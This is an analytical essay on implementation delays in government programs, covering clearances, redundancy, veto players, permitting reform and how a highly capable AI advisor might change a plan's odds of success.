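Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over, had far more participants than Oakland's jobs program and started on the date set by law. President Johnson signed it on July 30, 1965, and coverage began on July 1, 1966, for about nineteen million people. Thousands of hospitals had to join, private insurers had to process the bills, and the main doctors' association had fought the idea for years.

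Hardly any of these participants could stop the program alone. A hospital that stayed out gave up its own payments but did not prevent a hospital in the next county from treating Medicare patients. The arrangement was pooled, as it was among the broadband states. The Social Security Administration, which ran the program, also already had much of what it needed. It sent monthly checks to most older Americans, so it had their names and addresses, and people could enroll at its local offices across the country.

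Hospitals also had a strong reason to agree, since many of their older patients had struggled to pay. Medicare would not pay hospitals that segregated patients by race, and the incentive was strong enough that the great majority had accepted this second, much more controversial condition by the day the program began.

The government encouraged this cooperation by agreeing to cover whatever reasonable costs hospitals reported, which also helped push up spending in later years. EDA also offered money, but on terms that World Airways disliked.

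Medicare shows that a program with thousands of participants can meet its deadline if few of them are indispensable and most gain from taking part. It doesn't show how often this happens. Choosing Medicare because it went well skews the evidence, as does choosing Oakland because it went badly.

### Which programs researchers study

The choice of cases has shaped the field. In *What Happens on the Ground*, Hupe finds that the typical implementation study still looks at one program, starts from the official goals and records how far the results fell short. Sometimes an obvious failure prompted the study. He also recalls an older complaint by Goggin and others that the field has too many variables and too few cases, so a researcher who finds a dozen possible causes in one program cannot tell which mattered.

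Studying only failures can make a harmless feature look like a cause. Suppose four in five federal programs need several organizations to cooperate, and this makes no difference to whether they succeed. A researcher who studies ten failures will find about eight with several organizations and may well blame the number of organizations. It is plausible that such programs are this common. Winter and colleagues cite work by Hall and O'Toole showing that, as early as the mid-1960s, arrangements spanning governments, sectors and agencies were the preferred way to carry out American national policies.

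Selection can also work the other way, making joint action look easier than it is in studies of adopted programs. If officials expect that a plan will need too many agreements, they may never propose it, or a legislature may drop it without a vote, leaving no program to study. The programs that are adopted may be the ones whose sponsors already had most of the participants on their side.

None of the studies described here relates the number of clearances a program needed to whether it was completed. To test that relationship properly, researchers would have to list the clearances when a program was adopted, before anyone knew how it would turn out. A count made afterward, like the one for Oakland, would include decision points that the program's problems had created.

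The federal program ratings would be one place to start, since they cover good programs as well as bad ones. But somebody would have to trace the decision points of every program in the sample, and the Oakland program alone had thirty. The broadband grants may be more practical to study. Fifty-six states and territories went through the same federal approvals under the same law, and they differ in how often NTIA sent their plans back, how many companies they must sign contracts with, and how many permits those companies need. Within a few years it should be clear which of them finished, and when.

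## Why sign-offs exist and what happens when they are removed

Listing every clearance in the broadband program would not show which ones were worth the wait. Clearances serve at least four purposes, and removing one to save time may leave its purpose unmet.

Some clearances keep a program legal. A federal lawyer who reads a training plan checks that Congress authorized that use of the money. If nobody checks, a court may stop the program after the government has spent the money. Other clearances control spending. EDA's power to refuse the Port of Oakland another $5 million held up the hangar, but a builder who knows that the funder can't refuse has little reason to estimate costs honestly. Others protect people who have no part in planning a project but have to live with it, such as the neighbors of a pipeline. Some exist because a second reader finds mistakes the first one missed.

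Anyone deciding which clearances to cut needs to know what purpose each one serves. A second lawyer who answers the same legal question may add little, but a second engineer may find a crack that the first missed. The neighbors of a proposed pipeline need somebody to speak for them, and an agency that wants it built can't do that well, however competent it is.

### The case for duplication

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplicate reviews, which reformers have often treated as waste. He began with a flight that landed safely despite a rudder fault, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is a very redundant system.

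He thought that organizations needed redundancy for the same reason. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his argument that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. He wanted governments to try several competing strategies at once and keep them separate, since a plan is an experiment and needs something to be compared with. The post applies this to the F-35 fighter. Once the Defense Department had committed to one aircraft for decades, it had no alternative that could show whether the choice was a mistake.

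The arithmetic is the same as for the seventy clearances, but here it helps the government. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 70 percent of serious errors. Each misses 30 percent, so all three miss 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 2.7 percent. The next table also shows the loss of sound plans, assuming each reviewer wrongly rejects one in ten.

| Reviewers | Serious errors that all of them miss | Sound plans that all of them approve |
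|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Each additional reviewer catches far fewer bad plans than the one before but rejects nearly as many sound ones. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious error. For every hundred plans, a third reviewer stops about 0.6 more bad ones and rejects about seven more sound ones, so adding one is worthwhile only if a bad plan does more harm than the loss of about twelve sound ones. For a fourth reviewer, the figure is about thirty-five. A bad plan for a nuclear reactor may be far more likely to do that much harm than one for a bicycle lane.

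If sponsors can ask again, a wrongly rejected plan is only delayed, so extra reviewers seem to do less harm. But resubmission also helps bad plans. If a sponsor can submit an unchanged bad plan twice to each of the three reviewers, it will get past all of them 13 percent of the time instead of 2.7 percent. Reviewers can prevent this by recording their objections and insisting on a correction.

Independence is as doubtful for reviewers as it was for approvals. Some engineers have tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The blog Shape of Code describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs by different people sometimes contained the same mistake. Suppose that each reviewer still catches 70 percent of serious errors overall, but that one in ten is invisible to all of them, perhaps because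 they rely on the same forecast. Three reviewers then miss 11 percent of errors, four times the original figure. Officials who check a superhuman advisor's plan against the advisor's own data could have the same problem.

Reviewers may also work less hard when they know that others will check. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work on redundancy took agencies' behavior as given and so left out competition and collective action problems. In his model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want a different policy from the politician they serve. The effect could be large. If three reviewers rely on one another so much that each catches only 30 percent of errors, together they miss 34 percent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

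### Who can block a change in policy

Even when a plan has no errors for a reviewer to catch, people may refuse it because they don't want it. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of political systems around such refusals. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change in the status quo.

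Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. He starts with the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires, which in the United States are the House, the Senate and the president. Where the same coalition always controls an institution, he counts the parties in that coalition instead, since each of them can block a change. Finally, he removes any player whose agreement adds no restriction.

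For example, suppose the government spends $30 million a year on job training, and the House and Senate each prefer whichever amount is closer to their own ideal. The House's ideal is $50 million, so it will accept any amount between $30 million and $70 million. The Senate's ideal is $60 million, so it will accept any amount between $30 million and $90 million. The two can therefore agree on anything between $30 million and $70 million, a range that Tsebelis calls the winset of the status quo.

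Suppose a president must also agree. A president whose ideal is $55 million would accept up to $80 million, so anything the House and Senate could agree on is still possible. Tsebelis describes this president as absorbed by the other players. A president whose ideal is $35 million would accept only up to $40 million, which leaves room for a small increase. If the president's ideal is $20 million, no change would satisfy all three.

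In the multiplicative model, a third clearance with a 90 percent chance cuts the chance of success by a tenth, whoever gives it. In Tsebelis's theory, it may change nothing or make agreement impossible, depending on the new veto player's preferences. Adding veto players can shrink the winset, the set of policies that could replace the status quo, but never enlarge it. Greater distance between the players' preferences shrinks it further, which makes policy harder to change.

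*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives two examples of governments that escaped a veto. In France, the Socialist president François Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority, so the majority passed the same measures as laws, which did not need his consent. In Europe, the Council of Ministers had in practice decided by unanimity until 1987, so every government had a veto. The Single European Act then let large majorities decide, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

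Tsebelis does not treat vetoes as a defect. He argues that people who like the status quo will value the players who can veto changes to it, while people who dislike it will complain of gridlock.

Tsebelis's theory would miss most of what went wrong in Oakland. Congress and the president had already agreed to create and fund EDA, and his main analysis deliberately leaves out courts and individual officials. It also doesn't account for an office that favors a plan but doesn't act on it. His theory is better at explaining which laws can pass, while counting clearances is better at explaining how much work remains afterward. Tsebelis cites evidence that supports his theory, but in at least one later test, economic crises and changes of government predicted reform, while the distance between veto players did not.

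### Going around the bureaucracy, or coordinating it

Pressman and Wildavsky doubted two popular remedies for delay. The first is to bypass the bureaucracy by giving an urgent program to a new unit with energetic staff and direct access to top officials. EDA was a new agency, and its Oakland task force was a second attempt to avoid routine, this time within the agency.

The arrangement worked while the agency's head, Eugene Foley, cared about Oakland and could overrule people. He left within a year of the program's announcement, and his special representative, Amory Bradford, left at about the same time. The projects then went back to the ordinary staff, who had not chosen them and had other work. A task force could announce a hangar, but EDA's regular engineers and lawyers always had to approve the drawings and contracts. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that a new organization's advantages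 come mostly from being new, and fade as it acquires its own rules, clients and backlog.

They objected that the word "coordination" hides the disagreement it is supposed to settle. Coordination means coercion if one participant can order the others to act, and otherwise it means winning their consent, which was the manager's problem in the first place. An instruction to coordinate doesn't specify which of these the manager should attempt, and it provides neither the authority to coerce nor anything to bargain with.

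Reformers also use the word to mean removing overlap, which can destroy the redundancy that Landau valued. Still, the criticism seems a little too broad, because a shared calendar or a single application form needs no coercion. Either may be enough when offices are late only because they don't know what the others are doing, though neither would have got World Airways to act.

### A vaccine and a highway

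Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, is probably the best-known success at cutting delay. New vaccines had usually taken years, but the government announced the program in May 2020 and the Food and Drug Administration had authorized two vaccines by December.

Most of the time saved came from running steps in parallel that companies normally run in sequence. Makers began large trials before smaller ones had finished. They also manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, a risk companies would not normally take with their own money. The government took on that risk by paying for factories and ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so a failed vaccine would waste public money without causing delay.

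The program also followed Landau's advice to pursue competing strategies separately, backing six vaccines built on three technologies. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of being ready by the end of the year, the chance of having at least one would be 98 percent. The chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus. Two were ready in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in mid-2022. The other two never received American authorization.

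The government did relax some protections. Officials used contracts that avoided parts of the normal purchasing rules. The FDA used its emergency powers to decide after about two months of follow-up in the typical volunteer, whereas a full license would have required at least six. Federal law also shielded the manufacturers from most lawsuits, so people who believed a vaccine had injured them had to apply to a compensation fund that has paid few claims.

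The main safety checks stayed in place. The Pfizer and Moderna trials together enrolled about 74,000 people, independent boards monitored the results, and the FDA published its analysis before outside advisers met in public. These checks could still stop a trial or a shipment. The American trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine halted for almost seven weeks in the autumn of 2020 after a participant fell seriously ill. In early 2021, a contractor's plant in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson vaccine with ingredients for AstraZeneca's. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, and none of the material reached the public.

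Estimates of the program's cost vary, but $18 billion is a common figure. That was small compared with the cost of the pandemic, but few programs can justify paying for six products in the hope that two or three will work. The government was also nearly the only buyer, the president wanted the result before an election, and scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. The program slowed down when it had to rely on others. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about three million had received a dose by then, because states, hospitals and pharmacies had to give the injections and many were not ready.

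The repair of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia was a much smaller job. On June 11, 2023, a gasoline tanker crashed and burned beneath the highway, killing the driver and bringing down a section of bridge. Traffic was running again twelve days later.

Governor Josh Shapiro's emergency proclamation let the state skip competitive bidding, and the state hired a contractor already working on the highway nearby. Instead of waiting for new steel beams, crews filled the gap with a light material made from recycled glass and paved over it. They worked around the clock, and officials who could make decisions were on hand. The road they built was temporary, and building the permanent bridge took many more months.

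The state kept union labor and engineering inspections. Federal rules already exempted emergency repairs that restore a road to much the same design on the same land, so the state did not need to set aside environmental law. Early estimates put the whole repair at $25 million to $30 million, most of it federal money. Without competing bids, nobody can say how much of that a slower process would have saved, though every day of closure was expensive for drivers and freight companies.

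Tsebelis's theory helps explain why both efforts met so little resistance. A broken highway and an uncontrolled epidemic are so bad that almost everyone prefers almost any repair to leaving things as they are. The highway already existed, so the state did not have to take anyone's house or choose a route. A new highway through Philadelphia would have had many opponents, even with the same engineers. These cases are good evidence that agencies can move quickly, but much weaker evidence that they could do so on a project some people want to stop.

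### The dispute over American permits

*Abundance* (2025), by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, argues that American liberals have made it too hard to build the things they say they want. One of its examples is the Philadelphia repair. Pennsylvania's transportation secretary estimated in the book that normal procedures would have taken one to two years before construction began. A larger example is California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008 with a promise of trains between San Francisco and Los Angeles by 2020. It had not carried any passengers when the book came out.

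Klein and Thompson think that governments add requirements one at a time and rarely ask whether a project can meet them all. They do not blame any single rule, because each requirement, whether for public hearings, local hiring, small contractors or cleaner air, has a good reason behind it and a group that would defend it. Their argument is close to Pressman and Wildavsky's, but Klein and Thompson treat many of the clearances as choices that a government could reverse.

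Critics on the left argue that the book underrates private power. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, found it unclear whether the book's program was a modest reform or broad deregulation, and thought it gave too little space to large companies that profit from scarcity. An electric utility, for example, may fight a power line that would bring in cheaper competitors, and a shorter environmental review would not end its opposition.

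Other critics question the diagnosis. The dispute centers on the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. About 95 percent of federal decisions under NEPA use a short form of review for minor actions, and fewer than 1 percent need a full environmental impact statement. John Ruple and colleagues studied about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced much of the delay to staff shortages, unstable budgets and slow information from applicants. But the few projects that need a full statement include many of the largest, so they could still account for much of the country's delayed construction.

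In May 2025, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* narrowed what agencies must study. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. The responsible board had written a 3,600-page impact statement, but a lower court rejected it for paying too little attention to the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway, though three gave narrower reasons. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, that courts owe agencies substantial deference, and that a flaw in a statement does not automatically cancel an approval.

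Congress was already working on its own changes, and the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 to 196 in December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025). Holland & Hart's *House Committee Advances SPEED Act* (2025) says that the bill's sponsors wanted to write key parts of the Seven County decision into law. They also argued that amendments from 2023, which set deadlines of one year for shorter assessments and two years for full statements, had not worked as well as Congress intended.

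A wider deal looked difficult because, as McCarthy noted in *The Fall of Permitting Reform*, four committees shared control of the subject and each party distrusted the other's preferred energy projects. Republicans saw new transmission lines as help for wind and solar power, while Democrats feared that the administration would speed up oil and gas projects and keep blocking renewables.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators solved this by putting limits on lawsuits, new federal powers over transmission lines, protection for existing permits and a charge on data centers into one bill of more than 400 pages, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. They introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it on November 19 by 62 to 33, with fifteen Democrats in favor, as the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) reports. The House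 passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later.

National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) sets out the deadlines in the bill as introduced. An agency would have 60 days to decide whether an application is complete and another 60 to choose the level of review. The two-year limit for a full statement would remain, and agencies would then have up to 120 days to decide the other permits. If every office used all its time, the process would take about two years and eight months. The Associated Press cites a study that found reviews often take nearly five years.

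Setting a deadline doesn't provide the staff to meet it, but the bill also had a part on hiring and retention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). That part matters if Ruple and colleagues are right about what causes delay.

The changes to lawsuits go further. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to bring many kinds of challenge. According to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), they must generally have raised the issue in detailed comments during the review, and a court that finds a NEPA violation must generally send the matter back to the agency rather than cancel the permit or halt the work. In the original bill, the agency would have had 180 days to correct the flaw, and construction could have continued meanwhile.

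In Landau's terms, Congress has kept the last reviewer but taken away most of that reviewer's power to act. This may do little harm when the flaw is a missing paragraph in a statement. But if nobody noticed a wetland, the builder may have filled it in before the agency corrects the mistake. Supporters can answer that courts were a poor place to catch such mistakes, since a lawsuit comes at the end of a review, when changing the design costs most. Requiring opponents to raise objections earlier also gives the agency a chance to address them, but it favors groups that can afford lawyers and engineers while the review is still open.

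The law also protects permits already in effect. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* says that agencies generally can't revoke, suspend or materially change them, except in cases such as fraud, violations of law and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. This protects wind farms from a hostile administration, which had been one of the Democrats' main worries. It probably would not have saved the states' charger program, because the states lost access to money, not a permit. The rule will also make it harder for a later president to withdraw approval from a gas pipeline, and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some Democrats objected for that reason.

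Labor unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups all supported the law, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it. IFP, a think tank that favors easier building, said in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) that the bill would be the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permits in modern American history. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history, and both descriptions could be accurate.

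Energy Secretary Chris Wright claimed that more than a trillion dollars' worth of approved and funded projects were waiting only for permits. If he is right, much construction should start within a few years. The arguments of *Abundance*'s critics suggest that many of those projects also need something else, such as a utility's consent, a state permit or a customer. The bill as introduced gave agencies 180 days after enactment to rewrite their procedures, so they would finish around the beginning of June 2027.

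## What a superhuman advisor could change in a government plan

The permitting law of 2026 shortened reviews by changing what agencies and courts may do. A superhuman advisor can't change those rules, but it can influence which plan officials choose, what they ask other people to agree to, and when they ask. These choices affect every number in the calculations so far, but some numbers much more than others.

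### Designing a plan with fewer clearances

A superhuman advisor may help most at the design stage, by proposing a plan that depends on fewer parties' agreement. EDA's hangar project depended on the Port, an airline and everyone who had to approve the training. An advisor in 1965 could have proposed paying any Oakland employer a subsidy for each long-term unemployed resident it hired and kept. That plan would not have required a hangar, and an employer that disliked the terms could have stayed out without stopping anyone else from taking part.

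But Congress had created EDA mainly to pay for public works, so a wage subsidy might have needed a new law. Suppose such a law would remove the need for fifty clearances and has a 30 percent chance of passing. If each clearance has a 95 percent chance of being granted, the chance of getting all fifty is only 8 percent, so going to Congress seems much more likely to succeed. But if officials can ask for each clearance twice, the chance of getting all fifty rises to 88 percent, and going to Congress is a mistake. An advisor that misjudged how often officials could ask again might recommend the wrong route, however well it designed both.

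New technology can also reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes what powerful AI might achieve if things go well and gives malaria as an example. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment each time they catch it, and a one-time vaccine would make the logistics much simpler. Releasing altered mosquitoes would take one or a few central actions instead of a campaign to reach millions of people. Mosquitoes cross borders, though, so neighboring governments would probably want a say. As with the wage subsidy, the better design needs fewer clearances, but some are harder to get.

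### Better arguments

An advisor could raise p, the chance that an office grants each clearance, by finding objections before the office does. Some refusals come from a missing form, a budget that doesn't add up, or a clause that conflicts with a department's rules. If such mistakes cause two of the five refusals in every hundred requests, drafting without them would raise p from 0.95 to 0.97. Over seventy clearances, this would raise the chance of success from 3 percent to 12 percent. To raise p further, the advisor would have to change what people want, or at least what they believe about the plan.

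AI systems can already change people's opinions in a short conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and each prepared for about eight hours. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

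In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

An official's clearance is a different kind of decision from the ones in these experiments, where people had at most a pound at stake and no budget to protect or superior to satisfy. An HEW official who approved a training plan would be committing the department and might have to defend the decision later. For some clearances, the effect also has to last. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from the first three experiments five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A brief effect might be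 enough to get a contract signed, and the contract would hold even if the signer's enthusiasm faded, but it would not have kept World Airways committed to its hiring plan for years.

An official who takes the advisor's arguments into a meeting also has to present them at human speed, and so loses most of the AI's advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Still, the advisor might make an ordinary official about as persuasive as a champion debater. That would be a real improvement, since the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and ordinary people by 4.7.

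### Faster drafts and slower reviewers

An advisor could correct a refused proposal the same afternoon. In the FDA's HIV drug program, applications that drew a deficiency letter typically took thirteen months longer. If applicants spent seven of those months correcting their applications and the FDA spent six reviewing the corrections, instant drafting would save only the seven months. Review could even take longer, because the FDA would have more to read if every applicant drafted faster.

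Software companies have already faced this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other developers normally check before it is merged. The company approached the target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

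The company coped mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew to cover 84 percent of pull requests. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, so perhaps the skipped reviews would have caught little. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, including those that make code harder to maintain.

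If an agency kept every human review, applications would queue. Suppose an office can review ten applications a week and receives eight, at irregular intervals. In the standard model of a single queue, an application spends half a week there on average. If the office receives nine and a half a week, the average is two weeks, so about a fifth more applications quadruples the average time. Above ten a week, the backlog keeps growing. If only one applicant had the advisor, it would cause little congestion. Quick paperwork would fall far short of giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.

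In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the faster work reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent, and releases (finished versions offered to users) by 30 percent. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

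The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favor is that people still do the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and 0.25 means not easily at all. A simplified version of their model shows how strict this is. Let D be the amount of drafting and R the amount of review, both starting at 1 and with equal weight:

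output = (½D⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. On these assumptions, if review stays the same, output rises by 21 percent when drafting doubles and by only 26 percent when drafting becomes unlimited.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, and an agency might see worse results. A company can freely change its review rules, but an agency can't let a computer program make a decision that the law requires a named official to make. Developers can also withdraw a faulty release far more easily than a government can remove a bridge. But some government reviews only check that an application is complete, and AI could also speed those up.

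He and colleagues found that AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in newer codebases, but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. Many agencies have old computer systems and old rules, so the lower figure may be the better guide, though the comparison is loose. The announcement had little effect, and output rose as individual developers started using the tools and gained experience with them. A president who ordered every agency to consult an advisor should probably expect a similarly slow start.

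### Better order and prepared alternatives

Changing the order of requests is easy because it usually needs nobody's permission. In the earlier example, asking everyone involved in a decision at the same time cut the time needed from 87.5 months to about 45. An advisor could also identify the participant most likely to refuse for good, so that the agency can ask them first. Suppose a plan takes five years, and one participant, whose review takes a year, has a 60 percent chance of giving a final refusal. A refusal wastes five years if that review comes last, but only one if it comes first. The order doesn't change the plan's chance of success, but putting the review first lets the agency start on something better four years sooner if the plan is refused.

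The advisor could also prepare a substitute for each participant. If each of the seventy clearances has a 95 percent chance, and a substitute works 80 percent of the time when the original participant fails to clear, the chance per clearance rises to 99 percent. The program's chance of success then rises from 3 percent to 49 percent. If only half the clearances have substitutes, it rises to 12 percent. State broadband officials could look for another company when one withdrew, but they had no substitute for NTIA.

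### Seventy clearances cut to twenty

Suppose an advisor reduces a plan from seventy clearances to twenty and raises p to 0.97. The next table shows what each change contributes. Its last two rows add five clearances that advice does not affect, each with an 80 percent chance of success and no second attempt.

| Plan | One attempt at each clearance | Up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clearances at 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
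| 70 clearances at 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 20 clearances at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 20 clearances at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 70 at 0.95, plus the five | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 20 at 0.97, plus the five | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The original plan has a 0.03 chance of success with one attempt at each clearance and a 0.84 chance with two. The advisor's plan raises these to 0.54 and 0.98. Since a patient manager could ask twice without the advisor, the advisor deserves credit for the improvement from 0.84 to 0.98, and for the months it saves by eliminating so many requests.

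The five extra clearances matter more than everything else in the table. The chance of getting all five is 0.80⁵, or 0.33, so the program cannot do better than that even if every other participant is certain to agree. With second attempts at the other clearances, the advisor's plan succeeds 32 percent of the time and the original plan 28 percent, so removing fifty clearances and improving every argument adds less than five percentage points. Eliminating just one of the five would raise the limit to 41 percent, so a sensible manager would have the advisor work on those five first.

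The numbers are illustrative, and a program might have no such clearances or a dozen. The most useful thing to know about a real plan would be how many participants will give the same answer no matter how good the advice is.

The time an advisor can save is similarly limited. If analysis and drafting take four years of a ten-year schedule, an advisor that did both instantly would leave six years. A still better advisor could not draft any faster, but it might shorten the remaining six years by reordering the work. A shorter schedule also makes success more likely, because the program has less time in which to lose a partner it cannot replace. If the chance of such a loss is 1 percent each month, the program has a 30 percent chance of keeping all its partners for ten years and a 48 percent chance of keeping them for six.

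### What advice cannot supply

An advisor may find a forgotten law that gives an agency the legal authority to act, and lawyers miss such laws often enough for this to be valuable. But the advisor cannot give EDA the power to overrule HEW, and a court need not accept the advisor's reading of a law.

The advisor also cannot consent on behalf of opponents. It could help with opponents who have misunderstood a plan, or who would accept compensation that nobody has thought of offering. But a landowner who wants to keep a house, or a president who wants to spend less on job training, may understand the plan perfectly. The advisor cannot find a compromise if no version of the plan is better than the status quo for everyone who has to agree.

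Better documents don't shorten waiting periods set by law or regulation. The 97 days of checks in the new broadband round give people time to object. Even if an advisor drafted the list overnight, the agency would still have to wait the 97 days, though the advisor could arrange for it to do other work in the meantime.

Officials also have limited time to read a plan. At two minutes a page, a 300-page plan takes ten hours to read, so twenty officials would spend two hundred hours on it. The advisor could write a five-page summary, but the officials would then be approving the summary and trusting that the full plan matched it.

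It is harder to say why officials should trust a plan they can't check. Being convinced by an argument for a plan is weak evidence that the plan is good. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted its success, and that accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Suppose an advisor can convince an official of nine good plans in ten, but also of eight bad plans in ten. An official who gave a plan an even chance of being good should raise that chance to only 53 percent after being convinced. A careful official who knew this might become harder to persuade, which would lower p.

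Officials could judge the plan better from the advisor's record on questions with known answers, or from a small trial. But the most important results of a ten-year plan arrive late, after many of the officials who approved it have left.

People in business may defer to AI sooner. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to leave most big decisions to AI. This surprised the post's writer, because Narayanan is known for expecting AI to change society slowly. A chief executive can defer for a whole company, but each participant in a program like Oakland's has to decide separately.

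If all seventy participants deferred to the same advisor, the seventy clearances would amount to one. Assuming a 95 percent chance of approval at each clearance, the plan's chance of success would rise from 3 percent to 95 percent, but the government would lose seventy chances to notice a mistake. The participants might still disagree, because World Airways, for example, would ask whether the contract was good for World Airways, and an honest advisor might say it was not.

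### A fixed plan or one revised at every step

A government could ask the advisor for a complete ten-year plan and follow it, or it could carry out one step at a time, reporting each result and asking what to do next. The complete plan relies on forecasts for all ten years and on participants keeping their early agreements. The step-by-step approach relies on officials who can change course without restarting the approvals, and who still have access to the advisor and reason to trust it.

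Suppose a program has twenty steps, each with a 10 percent chance of a surprise that would ruin the plan as written. A fixed plan survives all twenty steps 12 percent of the time. If the advisor can repair nine surprises out of ten, and officials can adopt each repair at once, the program survives 82 percent of the time. If two participants have to approve each repair, with a 90 percent chance each and no second attempt, this falls to 58 percent, and with five participants it is 38 percent. Revision is still better than a fixed plan in this example, but needing more approvals removes much of the benefit.

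NTIA's 2025 rule change for the broadband grants may have saved a good deal of money, but it sent every state back to the bidding stage. Frequent revisions can also make partners reluctant to join. A company asked to invest in a plan that might change after every step would have much the same complaint as World Airways had about its contract. If this reluctance lowered p from 0.97 to 0.95, the twenty-clearance plan's chance of success on one attempt would drop from 0.54 to 0.36.

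As a compromise, officials could approve the limits of a revision in advance. EDA, for example, could have had permission to spend up to a fifth more on the hangar, or to replace World with another employer on the same terms. The advisor could then recommend changes within those limits without anyone needing a new clearance. Approving every possible response in advance would not work, because ten surprises that may or may not happen give 1,024 combinations, and no official could read a plan for each, even though the advisor could write them.

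How much a government needs to revise depends partly on how well the advisor can forecast. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that forecasting is unlike chess, where large amounts of computation give a decisive advantage. They think expert teams are already nearly as accurate as the available data allow.

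Scott Alexander, who cowrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are close to the maximum possible skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they do not regard human ability as fixed by biology. People forecast better with better data, training and tools, including AI, so advances in AI would also help the human teams.

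They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment is some evidence against it, since an AI system got people to give away about three times as much extra money as trained fundraisers did. But giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agency would give up part of its budget.

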